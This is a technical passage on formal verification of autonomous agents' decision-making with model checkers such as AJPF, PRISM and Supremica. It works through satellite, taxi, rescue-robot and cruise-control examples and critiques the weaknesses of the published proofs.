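The checker then turns the negated formula into a Büchi automaton, a small machine that reads an execution one state at a time. This one needs only two states:

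| Automaton state | It can stay there | It can move |
|---|---|---|
| Watching (start) | Always | To "stuck", if the agent believes x is broken and does not believe it is fixed |
| Stuck (accepting) | While the agent does not believe x is fixed | Nowhere |

A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite execution if it can read all of it while visiting an accepting state infinitely often. When a thruster breaks, the automaton can move to "stuck", or it can stay in "watching" in case a later breakdown is the one that never ends. If the agent comes to believe that the thruster is fixed while the automaton is in "stuck", the automaton has no move and that attempt to read the execution fails. The checker therefore has to try both moves.

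Next, the checker combines the automaton with the program. Each state of the combination pairs a program state with an automaton state. One pair leads to another if the program can take that step and the automaton can read it. Because there are finitely many pairs, the checker only has to look for a path from the start to a loop that contains "stuck".

The model checker builds the pairs as it runs the program. At each branching point, it saves the program's state and follows one option. When it reaches a pair it has already examined, or one with no available moves, it backtracks to the latest branching point with an untried option. When it reaches an accepting pair, it checks whether the program can return to that pair, which would be a counterexample. If it has tried every option without finding such a loop, no execution breaks the requirement.

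The checker saves a lot of work by stopping at pairs it has already examined. With 256 combinations of percepts after each action, three actions give 256³ input sequences, or nearly 17 million. Many of these sequences leave the agent with the same beliefs, goals and intentions, and the checker examines what follows only once.

### Reading a counterexample

The satellite's agent does not satisfy the example requirement. A counterexample might look like this:

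| Step | Event | Automaton state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent requests a manoeuvre | Watching |
| 2 | `broken(x)` arrives, and thruster x is on its first fuel line | Stuck |
| 3 | The agent switches the thruster to its second line | Stuck |
| 4 | `broken(x)` is still present, so the agent waits | Stuck |
| 5 | Nothing changes, and the execution returns to step 4 | Stuck |

The agent's program may still be correct, because the second line might have burst too or a valve might have jammed. The engineer has to decide whether to change the program, weaken the formula or add an assumption that switching fuel lines always works. Dennis and colleagues made that assumption in one of their checks.

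They describe the faults they found but print no counterexamples. Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2019), in *Verification of Decision Making Software in an Autonomous Vehicle*, give more detail about a fault in a car. They studied part of the driving software that the company Zenuity was developing. This part manages the stages of a lane change and sends commands to the path planner. Earlier work had shown that the car could indicate right, check the traffic on the right, wait until it was clear and then move left. Selvaraj and colleagues checked the software against the requirement that the car always changes lane to the side it has indicated.

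Two model checkers, Supremica and TLC, found a violation. Supremica's counterexample had 43 events, while TLC's had only 5 steps. This is partly because the models differ. In the Supremica model, receiving a request, copying it and testing it are separate events, whereas one step in TLC can cover a whole function. TLC also used a breadth-first search, which examines every state one step from the start, then every state two steps away, and so on, so no counterexample is shorter than the first one it finds. A depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can, may return a much longer counterexample with many steps unrelated to the fault.

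Selvaraj and colleagues think counterexamples are the most useful thing a company gets for the effort it puts into formal verification. They suggest turning each counterexample into a test, so that developers can run the same sequence of events on every later version of the software.

### When the search does not finish

If a checker runs out of time or memory, any counterexample it has already found is still valid. If it has found none, the partial result is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many states remain. Two million states checked without a violation could be 99% of the total or 1%.

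An unfinished depth-first search does not cover a representative sample of executions, because it explores everything that can follow from its early choices before it tries the alternatives. It might spend two days on executions in which thruster x breaks immediately and never reach one in which the thruster breaks later. Random testing for the same two days could well cover a wider variety of situations. An unfinished breadth-first search gives a more useful result. If it completes 20 levels without finding a forbidden state, the engineer knows that no execution reaches one within its first 20 steps.

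### Results for the satellite

Dennis and colleagues ran their checks on a dual-core laptop. The table compares three of these checks. The number of input combinations is calculated assuming that each allowed percept can be present or absent independently.

| Thrusters that could fail | Allowed percepts | Input combinations per action | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 33 | 10 s |
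| One | 4 | 16 | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| Three | 8 | 256 | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |

From the first check to the last, the number of input combinations grew 64-fold, while the number of states and the time each grew about 500-fold. The formulas also differed between the checks, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the added input combinations.

The time also depends on how much computation the agent needs to produce each new state. AJPF covered between 3 and 7 states per second in these checks. It took more than an hour to cover 3,333 states, or less than one per second, in one check of the leader agent, which uses logical rules to work out whether every position in a formation is filled.

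### Two missing plans

The checker found two situations in which the agent's information changed faster than the programmers had expected. In one, the agent had already aborted its manoeuvre when it learned that a thruster had just broken. In the other, a thruster broke again after the agent had repaired it. The researchers added a plan for each situation.

The final code shows what was missing. The agent has four plans for a newly broken thruster, and their guards depend on whether it has aborted, whether it believes the thruster is repairable, and whether it believes the thruster has already been fixed. Without the two new plans, it would have had no response in five of the eight possible combinations:

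| The agent's beliefs | Combinations | Response | New plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not aborted, repairable, not yet fixed | 1 | Switch fuel lines | No |
| Not aborted, not repairable | 2 | Abort | No |
| Not aborted, repairable, already fixed | 1 | Abort | Yes |
| Already aborted | 4 | Delete the belief that the thruster is fixed | Yes |

A careful programmer could have drawn up this table without a model checker. Doing so for a whole program is much harder, because the relevant guards are scattered among many plans and other plans can change the beliefs involved.

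The real abstraction engine, and not just the random inputs, could easily produce a sequence in which a thruster breaks, recovers and breaks again. After a switch of fuel lines, the engine waits for a while and then withdraws `broken(x)` without measuring the pressure. If the pressure is still low, the next reading brings `broken(x)` back. By then, the agent should believe that the thruster is on its second line and can't be repaired, and one of the older plans would make the agent abort. The new plan covers the case where the agent still believes the thruster is on its first line. A tester using the gremlin would have had to think of that timing in advance.

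### What the satellite formulas leave out

The largest check proves less than its size suggests. According to its English description, the formula requires that, if planning succeeds, the agent eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that it has a broken thruster. The agent meets this requirement as soon as a thruster breaks, however it responds, so an agent that ignored every failure could pass.

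The check with one unreliable thruster has a stronger conclusion, that the agent eventually believes it is holding its position. But one of its assumptions is that a broken thruster never leads the agent to abort. Aborting is the agent's own decision, so this assumption restricts the agent as well as its surroundings. If the agent aborted whenever a thruster broke, the formula would still hold, because those executions would violate the assumption.

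This could happen through a simple programming error. In the printed code, the rule that decides whether a thruster is repairable refers to `thruster_line(X,1)`, while the abstraction engine supplies `thruster_bank_line`. The two names presumably match in the real program or are reconciled in code that the paper omits. If they weren't, the agent would never consider a thruster repairable, so it would abort every time, and the check would still succeed. The error would show up in a check of a separate formula that requires the agent to switch fuel lines when a thruster breaks and its second line is available.

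### Keeping the search small

As engineers add percepts, the number of states can quickly become unmanageable. Researchers call this state explosion, and there are several ways to limit it.

The easiest option is to leave percepts out, as Dennis and colleagues did for thrusters y and z in the check with one unreliable thruster. The result therefore doesn't cover failures of those thrusters. Readers can see this gap only because the paper lists the percepts that each check allowed.

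The researchers wanted to include all three thrusters in that check, but the formula's automaton became too large to build in a reasonable time. An assumption such as "every request eventually gets an answer" requires separate automaton states for when a request is outstanding and when it is not, so each assumption of this kind can double the automaton's size. The formula already had four assumptions, and covering y and z would have added four more.

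An engineer could instead put such assumptions into the program that supplies the percepts, for example by making it always answer a request for a manoeuvre. This makes the formula and the search smaller, but readers then have to check the code to learn what the proof assumes. Dennis and colleagues preferred to keep assumptions in the formula, where readers can see them.

Engineers can also group percepts that exclude each other. Suppose a car's agent receives `car_near`, `car_far` or `no_car` for each of four directions. Treating these twelve percepts as independent gives 4,096 combinations, but choosing exactly one for each direction gives 81. The engineer must then check separately that the abstraction engine never supplies two percepts for the same direction, because the model checker will no longer try that case.

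When there are several agents, checking them one at a time saves the most work. In a satellite formation, a typical check of one satellite's agent had 472 states, and a check of the leader had 1,381. Searching a leader and four satellites together could involve up to 1,381 × 472⁴ states, or nearly 70 trillion. The real number would be lower because the agents often wait for one another, but it would still be far more than AJPF could search. Separate checks require an argument to combine their results, and that argument has to assume that messages arrive.

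Another remedy, property-based slicing, deletes the parts of a program that cannot affect whether the formula holds. Dennis and colleagues were still investigating it for AJPF when they wrote their paper, and said that making AJPF faster was their most urgent problem.

### Exporting the agent to another checker

AJPF is slow because it executes Java code to produce every state. Izzo, Qu and Veres (2018), in *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning*, call this a significant bottleneck. To reduce this problem, an engineer can use AJPF only to generate a model of the agent, then check that model with Spin or with PRISM, a model checker that can handle probabilities. The engineer can test many formulas on the same model without running the Java code again. But AJPF still has to execute every path once to produce the model, and the engineer has to trust the program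 that converts it.

Izzo and colleagues avoided AJPF by designing a simpler type of BDI agent, called LISA, and a program that translates its code directly into PRISM's language in a few hundredths of a second. LISA treats goals as beliefs. It also responds to all new events in the same reasoning cycle, whereas Jason, the language it is based on, handles one per cycle. The model therefore does not need to record which events are still waiting, so it has fewer states.

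PRISM needs probabilities for the agent's inputs. For each sensor percept, and each report on whether an action has worked, the programmer supplies the chance that it will occur, the average number of cycles it takes and how much that number varies. Izzo and colleagues tried this on an agent for a boat that searches for mines, with ten plans and four percepts. The model had 270,268 states. PRISM took 38 seconds to build it and 2 seconds to calculate that the boat would complete its mission within 100 steps with a probability of at least 0.64.

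An AJPF result doesn't include a probability like this. For a mission that bad weather can interrupt, a probability is more informative than knowing only that success isn't certain. But the probability depends on the programmer's estimates. In the printed code, the chance of rough seas is 50%, and the chance that human operators then tell the boat to continue is 60%.

PRISM can also answer some questions that don't depend on the exact probability estimates. Izzo and colleagues give the example of calculating the highest possible probability that the agent steers left and right at the same time. If that probability is zero, the agent can never do both at once in the model. This works only if the programmer has given every possible event a probability above zero, because an event with zero probability is absent from the model, just like a percept that AJPF never supplies.

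### Checking the rules for conflicts

In *Hybrid Verification Technique for Decision-Making of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Al-Nuaimi, Wibowo and colleagues (2021) use two tools for a LISA agent that parks a car. Before the car drives, MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems, checks the agent's rules for inconsistency and instability. Rules are inconsistent if they require opposite things at the same moment, for example if one makes the car stop for a pedestrian while another keeps it moving because a lorry is close behind. Rules are unstable if applying them repeatedly never settles on an answer. While the car is moving, PRISM estimates the chance of success for each available action, and the agent picks the action most likely to succeed.

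MCMAS represents large sets of states as compact diagrams instead of examining the states one by one, which can make the search much faster. Consistency and stability are weak requirements, however, because rules that never conflict can still have gaps. In the extract that Al-Nuaimi and colleagues print, one plan stops the car if a pedestrian is less than 3 metres away, and another slows it if the pedestrian is more than 3 but less than 6 metres away. Neither plan applies at exactly 3 metres. A check for conflicts would not detect this gap, which could matter if the perception software rounds distances to whole metres.

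### Translating ordinary driving software

The lane-change software that Selvaraj and colleagues studied has no BDI agent. Its developers wrote it in MATLAB, a language often used for control software. The researchers translated it by hand so they could check it with three tools.

For Supremica, they described the code as a set of states with variables and conditions. Combining this model with the requirement produced 1,522,117 states, and Supremica found the fault in less than a second. It can simplify parts of a model before combining them, which avoids much of the work of a direct search. For TLC, they wrote 250 lines in TLA+, a language for describing how a system can change from one state to the next.

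The third tool, SPARK, is a restricted version of the programming language Ada. Programmers write conditions that must hold before and after each procedure runs, and the tool tries to prove them rather than searching through states. SPARK proved most of the conditions but not the one about lane changes, and it could not show whether the code was wrong or the other conditions were too weak. The other tools' counterexamples show that the code was wrong. SPARK is better suited to finding errors such as division by zero, which are awkward to include in the other two tools' models.

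The published figures show how differently these tools perform:

| Tool | System | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AJPF | Satellite agent, three thrusters able to fail | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| PRISM | Mine-hunting boat | 270,268 | 38 s to build the model, 2 s to check it |
| Supremica | Lane-change software | 1,522,117 | Under 1 s |

AJPF and Supremica ran on different computers, and their states are different too. A state in AJPF is a complete snapshot of a running Java program, while a state in Supremica is a position in the model and the values of 20 variables. Even so, the gap is so wide that an engineer with a large decision-making program will probably have to use a separate model.

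These tools require someone to translate the agent's code into a model. A mistake in the translation can hide a fault or create a false one, and someone has to update the model whenever the developers change the code. Selvaraj and colleagues also found the tools' lack of connection to ordinary development software a serious practical drawback. For a small GWENDOLEN agent, AJPF's slowness is easier to accept than the risk of a wrong translation. For a larger agent, an engineer could check a translated model first, then reproduce any counterexample in the real program and use AJPF on the most critical plans.

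### Developments by 2025 and 2026

AJPF may have become faster since the satellite study, but the evidence is weak. The road-junction checks that Alves and colleagues reported in 2021 ran at about 70 to 120 states per second, but they used a different agent and presumably a different computer, which may explain most of the improvement.

In their 2025 survey, Azaiez and colleagues found that 17% of papers on verifying autonomous robots used more than one formal approach, up from 13% in an earlier survey. They also report growing use of probabilistic methods and of runtime verification, which checks a system while it operates. Theorem proving has become somewhat more common too, and they suggest state explosion may be one reason. These are counts of papers, so they do not show whether the tools can now handle larger agents.

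## Auditing a published proof: the taxi agent

The taxi agent that Fernandes and colleagues verified in 2017 is small enough for an outsider to audit. Their paper describes the agent and its simulated surroundings and reports the result. Fernandes's undergraduate thesis, *Implementação e Verificação Formal de Planos de um Agente Racional* (2017), includes the plans and the exact formula.

### The simulated town

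On the town's square grid, X increases to the east and Y to the north. Some squares contain obstacles, which never move. The agent starts without a map, and each time it enters a square, the Java program that simulates the town sends it information about the four neighbouring squares.

A ride has a pick-up square and a drop-off square. The agent requests a ride, drives to the passenger, parks, drives to the destination, parks again and requests another ride until no passengers are left. It has nine actions:

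| Purpose | Actions |
|---|---|
| Finding its position and the direction of its destination | `localize`, `compass` |
| Handling rides | `get_ride`, `refuse_ride`, `park` |
| Moving one square | `drive` |
| Marking a square as useless for reaching the destination | `no_further_from` |
| Getting help after a crash | `call_emergency`, `get_assistance` |

There is no action for braking, because the taxi jumps from square to square and has no speed.

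The agent has four sets of plans, which cover rides, finding a way round obstacles, choosing what to hit when a collision is unavoidable, and recovering after a crash. Fernandes and colleagues present the check of the plans for unavoidable collisions, because a mistake there could have the worst effects.

The simulation can declare a collision unavoidable when obstacles or the edge of town block three of the four neighbouring squares. A random draw decides whether it does so. If it does, it treats the fourth square as temporarily blocked too, and labels the damage that each obstacle would do to the car as low, moderate or high. The agent then uses one of three plans. This is the first, with shorter variable names:

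```
+!choose_obstacle_collision [perform] :
    {B at(X,Y), B obstacle_damage(X,Y,Dir,low)} <-
    +!colide_obstacle(Dir,low) [perform];
```

The second and third plans are the same except that they have `moderate` and `high` in place of `low`. None of the guards checks whether a less damaging option exists. The agent prefers low damage only because that plan comes first in the list.

### Reading the formula

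In words, the requirement is that when a collision is unavoidable, the agent chooses a direction with low damage if there is one, and otherwise a direction with moderate damage if there is one. The formula, without the agent's name, is

```
□( ( ◇( B unavoidable_collision(_,_)
        ∧ B obstacle_damage(_,_,_,low) )
     ⇒ ◇G colide_obstacle(_,low) )
 ∧ ( ◇( B unavoidable_collision(_,_)
        ∧ ¬B obstacle_damage(_,_,_,low)
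        ∧ B obstacle_damage(_,_,_,moderate) )
     ⇒ ◇G colide_obstacle(_,moderate) ) )
```

AJPF does not allow variables in formulas, so Fernandes marks each omitted value with an underscore, which presumably matches any value. The names in the formula, including the misspelt `colide_obstacle`, match the names in the program.

The first half concerns low damage. Without the outer □, it would mean that if the agent ever has the two beliefs, it has the goal at some time, possibly before it acquires them. The □ applies the condition at every moment, including the moment when the agent acquires the beliefs, and from then on only a present or later goal satisfies it. The ◇ in front of the beliefs therefore makes no difference. The first half means that whenever the agent believes that a collision is unavoidable and that some obstacle would do low damage, it has the goal of a low-damage collision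 then or later.

"Then or later" does not tie the choice of obstacle to the same collision. Suppose a faulty agent hits a moderate obstacle when a low one was available. On its way back to the depot, it meets a second unavoidable collision and correctly picks a low obstacle. The second choice satisfies the formula for both collisions.

The formula also omits the direction, so it still holds if the low-damage obstacle is to the south and the agent adopts the goal `colide_obstacle(north,low)`. The printed plan avoids this mistake by taking the direction and the label from the same belief, but a reviewer has to read the plan to learn that, because the check doesn't test for it.

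A prohibition would be stricter:

□(G colide_obstacle(_,moderate) ⇒ ¬B obstacle_damage(_,_,_,low))

This formula requires that while the agent has the goal of a moderate-damage collision, it does not believe that a low-damage one is available. A bad choice violates the formula even if the agent later makes a good one. A similar formula would cover high damage, and the engineer could tie each formula to a direction by writing one for each combination of direction and label, twelve in total.

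### Choosing a collision and having one

The formula refers to a goal that the agent adopts several steps before the taxi moves. To carry out this goal, another plan sends the simulation a message that the current square is no use for reaching the destination, waits for confirmation, records the damage, and only then adopts the goal of driving in the chosen direction.

The formula is satisfied before any of these steps. AJPF would therefore report success even if the confirmation never arrived and the taxi stayed where it was, or if the programmer had typed `north` in place of the direction variable and the taxi drove north every time. Fernandes's formulas for avoiding obstacles refer to the action `drive` with a particular direction, so he could have written a formula about the movement itself.

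The check also depends on when the agent receives the labels. Suppose a collision has already been declared unavoidable, and the agent learns about a moderate obstacle first and a low one a moment later. Before the low label arrived, the second half of the formula would require a moderate collision, and after it arrived, the first half would require a low one. An agent that can choose only one collision would violate one of these requirements, and AJPF would return a counterexample. It returned none, so the simulation evidently delivers the labels in a way that avoids this. A real car's sensors would not classify three obstacles at the same instant.

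### The layout

The taxi starts at (2,1). Its only passenger is waiting at (4,1) and wants to go to (4,0). The three obstacles are at (1,1), (2,2) and (2,0), immediately west, north and south of the taxi.

The taxi starts at a standstill, with an empty square to its east and its passenger two squares away in that direction. Even so, in some executions the simulation treats a crash as unavoidable. This is a reasonable way to force the agent to choose, but the check cannot show whether the agent would recognise an unavoidable collision or take an available escape route.

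The layout does make a second collision less of a problem. Apart from the starting square, only (1,0), at the southern edge of town, has three blocked sides, and it lies away from the passenger. The agent also marks the starting square as useless for the current journey before it crashes. Most executions should therefore contain at most one unavoidable collision, and in those "later" can only refer to the choice the agent makes for that collision.

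AJPF covered 25,465 states, with a maximum search depth of 444, and the formula's automaton had 12 states. The check took 1 hour, 9 minutes and 58 seconds on a laptop. The search finished without reaching a limit, which is the evidence that AJPF covered every possibility in this layout. Fernandes treats the search depth as evidence of this, but the depth is only the length of the longest path that AJPF followed.

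### Counting the labels

Three obstacles, each labelled low, moderate or high, can be labelled in 3³ = 27 ways. In 2³ = 8 of these, no obstacle is low, which leaves 19 with at least one low obstacle. One of the 8 has only high obstacles, so the other 7 have at least one moderate obstacle but no low one.

However, in every example that Fernandes gives of an unavoidable collision, the simulation also labels the empty square. That would make 3⁴ = 81 labellings:

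| Labels | Obstacles only | Obstacles and the empty square | What the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one low | 19 | 65 | The goal of a low-damage collision |
| A moderate but no low | 7 | 15 | The goal of a moderate collision |
| All high | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| Total | 27 | 81 | |

The published numbers also suggest more than 27 labellings. If the depth of 444 counts the same states as the total, then 27 executions with a collision and one without could contain at most 28 × 444 = 12,432 states, less than half of the 25,465 that AJPF reported. With 81 labellings, the limit is 82 × 444 = 36,408, which is high enough to allow the reported total. This evidence is not conclusive, because a second collision in some executions would also add states.

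When every label is high, any behaviour satisfies the formula. This does little harm, because no choice is better than another and the third plan still gives the agent something to do.

The simulation assigns probabilities to the three labels, but these do not affect AJPF's result, which holds whether low-damage obstacles are common or rare.

### What the check rules out

The check can catch mistakes in the order of the plans. If someone swapped the plans for low and moderate damage, the agent would choose wrongly whenever both labels were present, as they are in 12 of the 27 labellings. AJPF would find this mistake, whereas a single random test would miss it 56% of the time if all 27 labellings were equally likely.

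A reader could spot the same mistake by looking at the three plans. But the whole program takes up about nine pages of the thesis, and the search also checks whether some other plan prevents the agent from making its choice.

The result applies to one layout. On a five-by-five grid, the smallest that contains this ride, there are 2,024 ways to place three obstacles with the taxi at (2,1). If each layout took 70 minutes to check, checking all of them would take about 98 days. Most would take less time, because the taxi would never be surrounded. The plans treat all directions alike, so a reviewer can reasonably expect the agent to choose well in other layouts, but this expectation comes from reading the code rather than from the proof. The best layouts to check first are those where the taxi can easily be surrounded twice, because the formula is weakest there.

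Obstacles in the model do not move, so the check does not cover an obstacle that moves after the agent has made its choice. Fernandes and colleagues leave moving obstacles and multiple lanes to future work, and they did not aim to evaluate a real application.

The check also assumes that the damage labels are correct, and the agent still relies on them after a crash, because it records the damage by copying the obstacle's label before impact. If the recorded damage is low, the agent waits for help and then continues the ride. If it is moderate, the agent abandons the ride and returns to the depot, and if it is high, the agent stops working. If an obstacle labelled low wrecked the steering, the agent would still plan to set off again.

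The most serious limit is in the requirement itself, because the labels measure damage to the vehicle, and a pedestrian does less damage to a car than a concrete wall does. In the model, an obstacle has only a position and a label, so nothing identifies it as a person. On a real street, an agent that followed this requirement perfectly, with accurate labels, would hit the pedestrian rather than the wall.

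### The rest of the agent

Fernandes and colleagues state that they formally verified all the agent's plans. The thesis gives the details, and a reviewer should read them before relying on this. In every check except the one for unavoidable collisions, the simulation made no random choices that led to different executions, so AJPF followed a single path. These are some of the results:

| Property | Obstacles | States | Time |
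|---|---|---|---|
| Finds its own position | 0 | 46 | 6 s |
| Requests a ride when it has none | 0 | 738 | 3 min 35 s |
| Refuses a ride if the pick-up square is blocked | 1 | 416 | 1 min 7 s |
| Goes round an obstacle | 1 | 458 | 1 min 46 s |
| Chooses the least damaging collision | 3 | 25,465 | 1 h 9 min 58 s |

The obstacle-avoidance result in the table is for one journey, from (1,0) to (2,2), with one obstacle at (1,2). This is a test drive with an automatic check of the outcome, and it shows that the plans worked on that journey. Most readers would take "formally verified" to mean much more than that.

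The first check in the table may establish nothing at all. Its formula is

◇A location ⇒ ◇P at(0,0)

but the paper calls the action `localize`, and none of the nine actions is called `location`. Unless the program uses a different name from the paper, the formula holds vacuously.

Fernandes did check one formula that had to fail. It required the taxi to sound its horn eventually, but the agent has no plan that does so, and AJPF returned a counterexample with 285 states. This confirms that the checker can report a failure in this setting. The corresponding test for the collision formula would be to swap the first two plans and see whether AJPF finds the fault.

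### A taxi that hands over control

Alves, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, revised the taxi so that it no longer chooses what to hit. They point out that people still disagree about how a car should choose between dangerous options, and that in some countries, such as Germany, it may be illegal to settle the question in advance with an algorithm. Their agent recognises three levels of emergency:

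| Level | The agent believes | If the human is ready | If the human is not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | It can avoid the obstacle | Keep control | Keep control |
| Orange | The surroundings are dangerous, for example icy | Hand over | Sound an alarm, slow down and keep control |
| Red | It cannot avoid the obstacle | Hand over | Sound an alarm and brake |

This removes the worst problem with the earlier requirement. The agent no longer needs damage labels, and it has no reason to prefer a pedestrian to a wall. Two of the four new formulas also refer to actions instead of goals, and tie them to the moment of the belief:

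□((B unavoidable_obstacle ∧ ¬B human_controller_ready) ⇒ A brakes)

□((B harsh_environment ∧ ¬B human_controller_ready) ⇒ A slow_speed)

As printed, though, both formulas are too strict for the agent. The agent sounds the alarm before it brakes, and AJPF's `A` refers only to the last action. Between these two actions, `A brakes` is false, so the agent violates the first formula.

The formulas also conflict. If an obstacle is unavoidable on an icy road and the human is not ready, the formulas require the last action to be both braking and slowing down. Alves and colleagues say that the two emergencies can occur together, and that the agent then follows the plan for the unavoidable obstacle because that plan comes first. The agent therefore brakes, and the second formula, which requires slowing down, fails.

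The names also need checking, because the printed plans use `unavoidable_obstacles` while the formulas use `unavoidable_obstacle`. This may be a misprint, but if the real files differ in the same way, the first formula holds vacuously, whether or not the agent brakes.

The requirement is weaker when the human is ready. The agent has to adopt the goal of handing over control, then or later, but the printed plan for an unavoidable obstacle does not brake first, so the person could take over a car that is about to crash. The agent must also judge correctly that the person is ready, an assumption that replaces the earlier one about damage. Alves and colleagues included the alarm and the brakes because, as they acknowledge, drivers cannot always be ready to take control.

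The town is still a simple grid, and the description of the verification omits the layout, the number of states and the running time. A reviewer can find these problems by examining the new requirements, but has less evidence of what AJPF checked than for the 2017 taxi.

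## From proved decisions to the vehicle's behaviour

AJPF's results concern an agent's beliefs, goals and actions, but people who share a road with the vehicle want to know what it will do. Engineers get from one to the other by assume-guarantee reasoning. They prove that the agent satisfies a formula φ, write down a condition ψ that the rest of the vehicle and its surroundings have to meet, and prove that the two together imply a claim ξ about the vehicle:

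(φ ∧ ψ) ⇒ ξ

The claim then holds wherever ψ holds. AJPF proves φ and the last step is ordinary logic, so most of the doubt is about whether ψ is true. If ψ is written out separately, someone who knows about brakes or radar can examine it without reading the agent's code.

### Finding a person in the rubble

Dennis and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that searches a collapsed building, which they reduce to a grid of three squares by three. The robot can detect a person only in its own square. Its agent moves to an unchecked square and repeats this until the sensors report a person or it believes that the whole area is empty. During the check, a stand-in for the sensors randomly reported a person or nobody, and the agent satisfied this formula:

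□¬B human ⇒ (◇B at(0,0) ∧ ◇B at(0,1) ∧ … ∧ ◇B at(2,2))

In words, if the agent never believes that it can see a person, it will at some time believe that it is in each of the nine squares. (Where the paper writes out all nine squares, it prints the □ in front of the whole implication. A robot that found the person in its second square and stopped there would violate that version, so this is presumably a misprint.)

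The formula is only about beliefs. To conclude that the robot will actually find the person, Dennis and colleagues add three assumptions, which together make up ψ:

- At every moment, the agent believes that it can see a person if, and only if, the robot is in the person's square.
- At every moment, the agent believes that it is in a square if, and only if, the robot is there.
- The person stays in one square of the grid.

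Suppose the robot never finds the person. Then, by the sensor assumption, the agent never believes it can see anyone, so by the formula it eventually believes it is in the person's square. By the movement assumption, the robot really is in that square, so by the sensor assumption the agent believes it can see the person, which is a contradiction. An automatic prover, the Logics Workbench, confirmed the argument for the nine squares.

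The proof fails without the assumption that the person stays still. Someone could crawl out of the last unchecked square into one that the robot has already marked as empty, and the robot would leave without them even though AJPF's result would still be correct.

The assumption about movement looks harmless, but the agent's own program breaks it. This is the plan for the first move:

```
+!leave : {~B at(X1,Y1), B unchecked(X,Y)} <-
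    +at(X,Y), move_to(X,Y);
```

The agent adds the belief that it is in the new square before it sends the command to go there. The belief is false until the robot arrives, so ψ is false during every search and the proof does not strictly apply to any of them. In practice, if `move_to` returns before the robot has arrived, or if the sensor is slow, the agent could mark a square as empty without having looked at it. A better assumption, which the control engineers can test, would be that each `move_to` finishes only when the robot has arrived and the sensor has reported on the new square.

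Dennis and colleagues use the same reasoning to combine results about two agents. The searching robot sends a message when it finds someone, and a second robot lifts the rubble. One check shows that the searcher always sends the message, and another shows that the lifter frees the person if it receives one. Together, the checks imply that if every message arrives, then whenever the searcher believes it has found someone, the lifter will eventually believe that the person is free. Checking the robots separately keeps the search in each check small.

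In a more realistic version, the lifter keeps removing rubble until its sensors indicate that the area is clear. AJPF can then show only that the lifter will either form an intention to free the person or believe that it has done so. To prove more, the researchers assume that whenever the lifter has this intention, it will eventually believe that the rubble is clear. The stronger result depends mostly on this assumption, which excludes every slab that is too heavy to lift. Almost any conclusion can be proved from strong enough assumptions, so a reviewer should check how much of the conclusion ξ is already contained in the assumptions ψ.

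### Cruise control: the agent's part

With the search robot, the assumptions about the physical world have no proof behind them. In another example, researchers had already proved the most important one. Dennis and colleagues wrote a GWENDOLEN agent for adaptive cruise control, a system that drives at a set speed but keeps its distance from the car in front. The agent can receive four percepts: `safe`, `at_speed_limit`, `driver_accelerates` and `driver_brakes`. Its goal is to reach the speed limit, and these lines, lightly edited, control when it speeds up:

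```
B can_accelerate :- B safe, ~B driver_accelerates,
                    ~B driver_brakes;

+!at_speed_limit [achieve] : {B can_accelerate} <-
    perf(accelerate), wait;
```

A separate plan passes on the driver's own use of the accelerator, but only while the agent believes `safe`. AJPF verified the formula

□(A accelerate ⇒ B safe)

for every combination of the four percepts, covering 7,127 states in about seven minutes. The agent therefore accelerates only when it believes that it is a safe distance behind the car in front. The formula leaves open what a safe distance is.

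### The distance test

The definition comes from a proof about motion in *Adaptive Cruise Control* (Loos, Platzer and Nistor, 2011), which models two cars on a straight lane. The car in front can do anything its engine and brakes allow. The car behind receives an update at least every ε seconds and may choose its acceleration freely only if it passes a distance test. Otherwise it must brake or, if already stopped, stay where it is.

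The test covers the same worst case as the earlier two-car example, with letters in place of numbers. The front car brakes at B, the hardest that any car can, just after an update. The rear car, travelling at v_f, doesn't detect this for ε seconds, and during that time it may be accelerating at the maximum rate, A. It covers

εv_f + Aε²/2

and reaches a speed of v_f + Aε. It then brakes, but its brakes may deliver only the guaranteed minimum, b. From its new speed it needs

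(v_f + Aε)²/(2b) = v_f²/(2b) + (A/b)(εv_f + Aε²/2)

to stop. Meanwhile, the front car travels v_l²/(2B) before it stops. Adding the rear car's two distances and subtracting the front car's gives the gap that the rear car needs:

gap > v_f²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f) − v_l²/(2B)

With the numbers from that example (both cars at 30 metres per second, b = 5, B = 8, A = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.5 seconds), this is again

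90 + 1.4 × (0.25 + 15) − 56.25 = 55.1 metres.

Loos and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera to show that a car that obeys the test never hits the car in front. Their proof relies on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that no permitted step can break. The invariant is that if both cars braked at that moment, the rear car would stop behind the front one. At 30 metres per second, this requires a gap of 33.75 metres. The rest of the 55.1 metres allows for the half second before the rear car detects what has happened.

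### A missing term

Dennis and colleagues reprint the distance test without the term εv_f. Both the conference paper by Loos and colleagues and their longer technical report include it, so the slip happened in the copying. The calculation becomes

90 + 1.4 × 0.25 − 56.25 = 34.1 metres,

which allows only 35 centimetres for the half-second delay, although the car covers at least 15 metres in that time.

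Suppose a car using the shorter formula was 35 metres behind another. The test would pass and the agent would accelerate. If the front car then braked as hard as possible, the rear car would hit it at about 14 metres per second, or 51 kilometres per hour. If the rear car had braked at once, it would have stopped 1.25 metres short.

The mistake may be only in the paper's text. Dennis and colleagues tested their agent in a Java simulation that calculated the distance test, and they do not print that code. AJPF would report success in either case, because the agent receives only the percept `safe` and never the distance used to calculate it. Dennis and colleagues write that they assume "safe" is calculated correctly, and that they did not aim to repeat the safety analysis. They wanted to show that the agent still respects the safety rule when it also has goals.

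A simple simulation would catch the error, which a review of the agent's code would never find. An engineer can place two simulated cars at the shortest distance apart that passes the distance check, let the rear car accelerate for ε seconds while the front car brakes fully, and see whether they collide.

### Do the two proofs fit together?

Even with the right formula, the two proofs together do not prove that the car will never hit the one in front. In the model by Loos and colleagues, a moving car that fails the distance test must brake and is not allowed to hold its speed. The agent's formula forbids only acceleration, so an agent that held 30 metres per second until it hit a stationary lorry would satisfy it.

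The agent does have a plan for braking:

```
-safe : {~B driver_brakes, ~B safe} <- perf(brake);
```

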